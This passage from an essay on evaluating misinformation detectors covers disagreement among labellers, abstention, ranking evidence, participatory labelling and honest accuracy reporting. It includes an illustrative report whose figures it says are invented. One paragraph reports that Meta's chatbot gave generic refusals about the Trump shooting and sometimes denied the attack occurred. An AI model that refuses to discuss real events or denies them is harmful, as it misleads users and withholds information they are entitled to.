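The two columns come from models with different training data, but each shows a clear pattern. A reader who saw only the 94.1% would not know that the model contradicted about one in eight of the answers people gave. The 94.1% also overstates the model's ability, because in about three-quarters of the clear pairs every labeller had answered "neutral".

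This is the nearest available evidence on using several label sets, but all the answers came from one pool of workers. A stronger test would score one detector against labels from different organisations, or under different rules for "half true". The main risk of reporting several scores is that developers would advertise the highest, so they should choose the primary score before running the test.

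In the table, people agreed much less on passages that labellers themselves had doubts about, so a detector that learned to abstain on those passages could avoid many errors. But it would then abstain on about half of this dataset. A developer who reports 94% without mentioning that the detector answered only half the questions again leaves out something users need. Labellers also missed some ambiguity, particularly in claims that were vague or lacked details.

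Declining to answer also has drawbacks. After the attack on Trump, Meta had its chatbot give a generic reply to questions about the shooting, because it might otherwise repeat false reports. Users complained that it was refusing to discuss the event, and Kaplan conceded that this could look like bias. In a few cases the chatbot still answered, and some of its answers denied that the attack had happened. A detector that abstains should therefore give a reason, such as "no reliable reports yet", and someone should check whether it abstains more often for some groups than for others. False claims it does not judge also remain unmarked unless a person reviews them.

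### Ranking evidence instead of giving a verdict

La Barbera, Milanese and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Classification*, propose replacing the verdict on a claim with a list of documents, ranked by how relevant, credible and factually correct they are. A person who asks whether a herb cures diabetes would see the best medical evidence first, and could learn that the herb helps slightly with one symptom, which neither "true" nor "false" would convey. Researchers built such systems for health questions in a series of shared tests from 2019 to 2022.

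Graded judgements may be more stable than categories, since raters of news sites agree more about the order of the sites than about which ones pass a cutoff. But La Barbera and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and they acknowledge that graded outputs are hard to calibrate and compare, and that researchers use words such as "credibility" and "reliability" inconsistently. They also acknowledge that a system may rank a sound document low because its reference material doesn't cover the subject.

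Ranking still requires someone to judge which documents are credible, so it moves the labelling problem without removing it. Ranking also suits people looking for an answer better than those who come across a rumour in their feed. A platform deciding whether to delete a post must eventually choose a cutoff.

### Letting more people label

Yee wants labellers to represent everyone whom a detector affects, and as many of those people as possible to consent to how it works. Yee sketches three ways to combine their judgements:

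- More than half of each group must accept the detector's outputs. Among polarised groups, this could leave most disputed posts without a label, as happens on Community Notes.
- Groups at greater risk get more weight. Yee's example is the Rohingya in Myanmar, where posts on Facebook incited violence against them. This is the most persuasive option, though someone must decide who is at risk.
- Each group gets a random weight. This favours nobody in advance, but a single draw could still give one group nearly all the influence over a detector that millions of people use.

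Yee does not report a trial or estimate the cost. One likely benefit is better knowledge, because people from a community may recognise sarcasm, slang or a local rumour that outsiders would misread. Neumann and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing labellers who share a culture with a post's subject and labellers who don't.

Even a fully representative group can be wrong. Yee imagines an isolated community where everyone believes in astrology and a detector flags posts that contradict astrology. Yee accepts that this detector would be valid for that community, even if it flagged astronomers' warning of an approaching asteroid. Yee argues that eighteenth-century bloodletting is different because some patients believed it was harming them, and the detector in that case would have ignored their views.

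Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on what people notice or prefer. Bloodletting, for example, would have been just as harmful if no patient had noticed. Wider participation could still help a team learn which mistakes a community most wants to avoid.

### When to write "disputed by fact-checkers"

The easiest change is to describe exactly what the labels record, as Uscinski and colleagues advise. For example, a developer who used publisher ratings could report that a detector "recognises articles from low-rated sites". This would stop people from assuming that anyone had checked the articles.

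The advice can be taken too far. Describing the picture of smiling agents as "disputed by fact-checkers" would suggest that the matter was still open, when anyone can compare the picture with the original. If a labeller has established that a claim is false, "false" is more accurate, and researchers can report the source and date alongside it.

### One accuracy claim, rewritten

Suppose a company announces that its detector "identifies health misinformation with 90% accuracy". A full report could be as short as the one below, whose figures are all invented. Apart from the specialist's recheck, it uses only records that the company should already have.

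> Three professional fact-checkers separately labelled 1,200 English-language health posts in April 2026, using guidance that national health agencies had published by then. We excluded 200 posts that they found unclear. The detector matched the majority label on 900 of the remaining 1,000: 665 of the 700 on which all three agreed (95%), and 235 of the 300 on which they split (78%). It wrongly flagged 70 posts labelled accurate, including 42 patients' accounts of side effects, and missed 30 labelled misinformation. A specialist rechecked a random 100 of the labels and disagreed with six. If that rate holds for the rest, the detector's true accuracy could be between about 84% and 96%.
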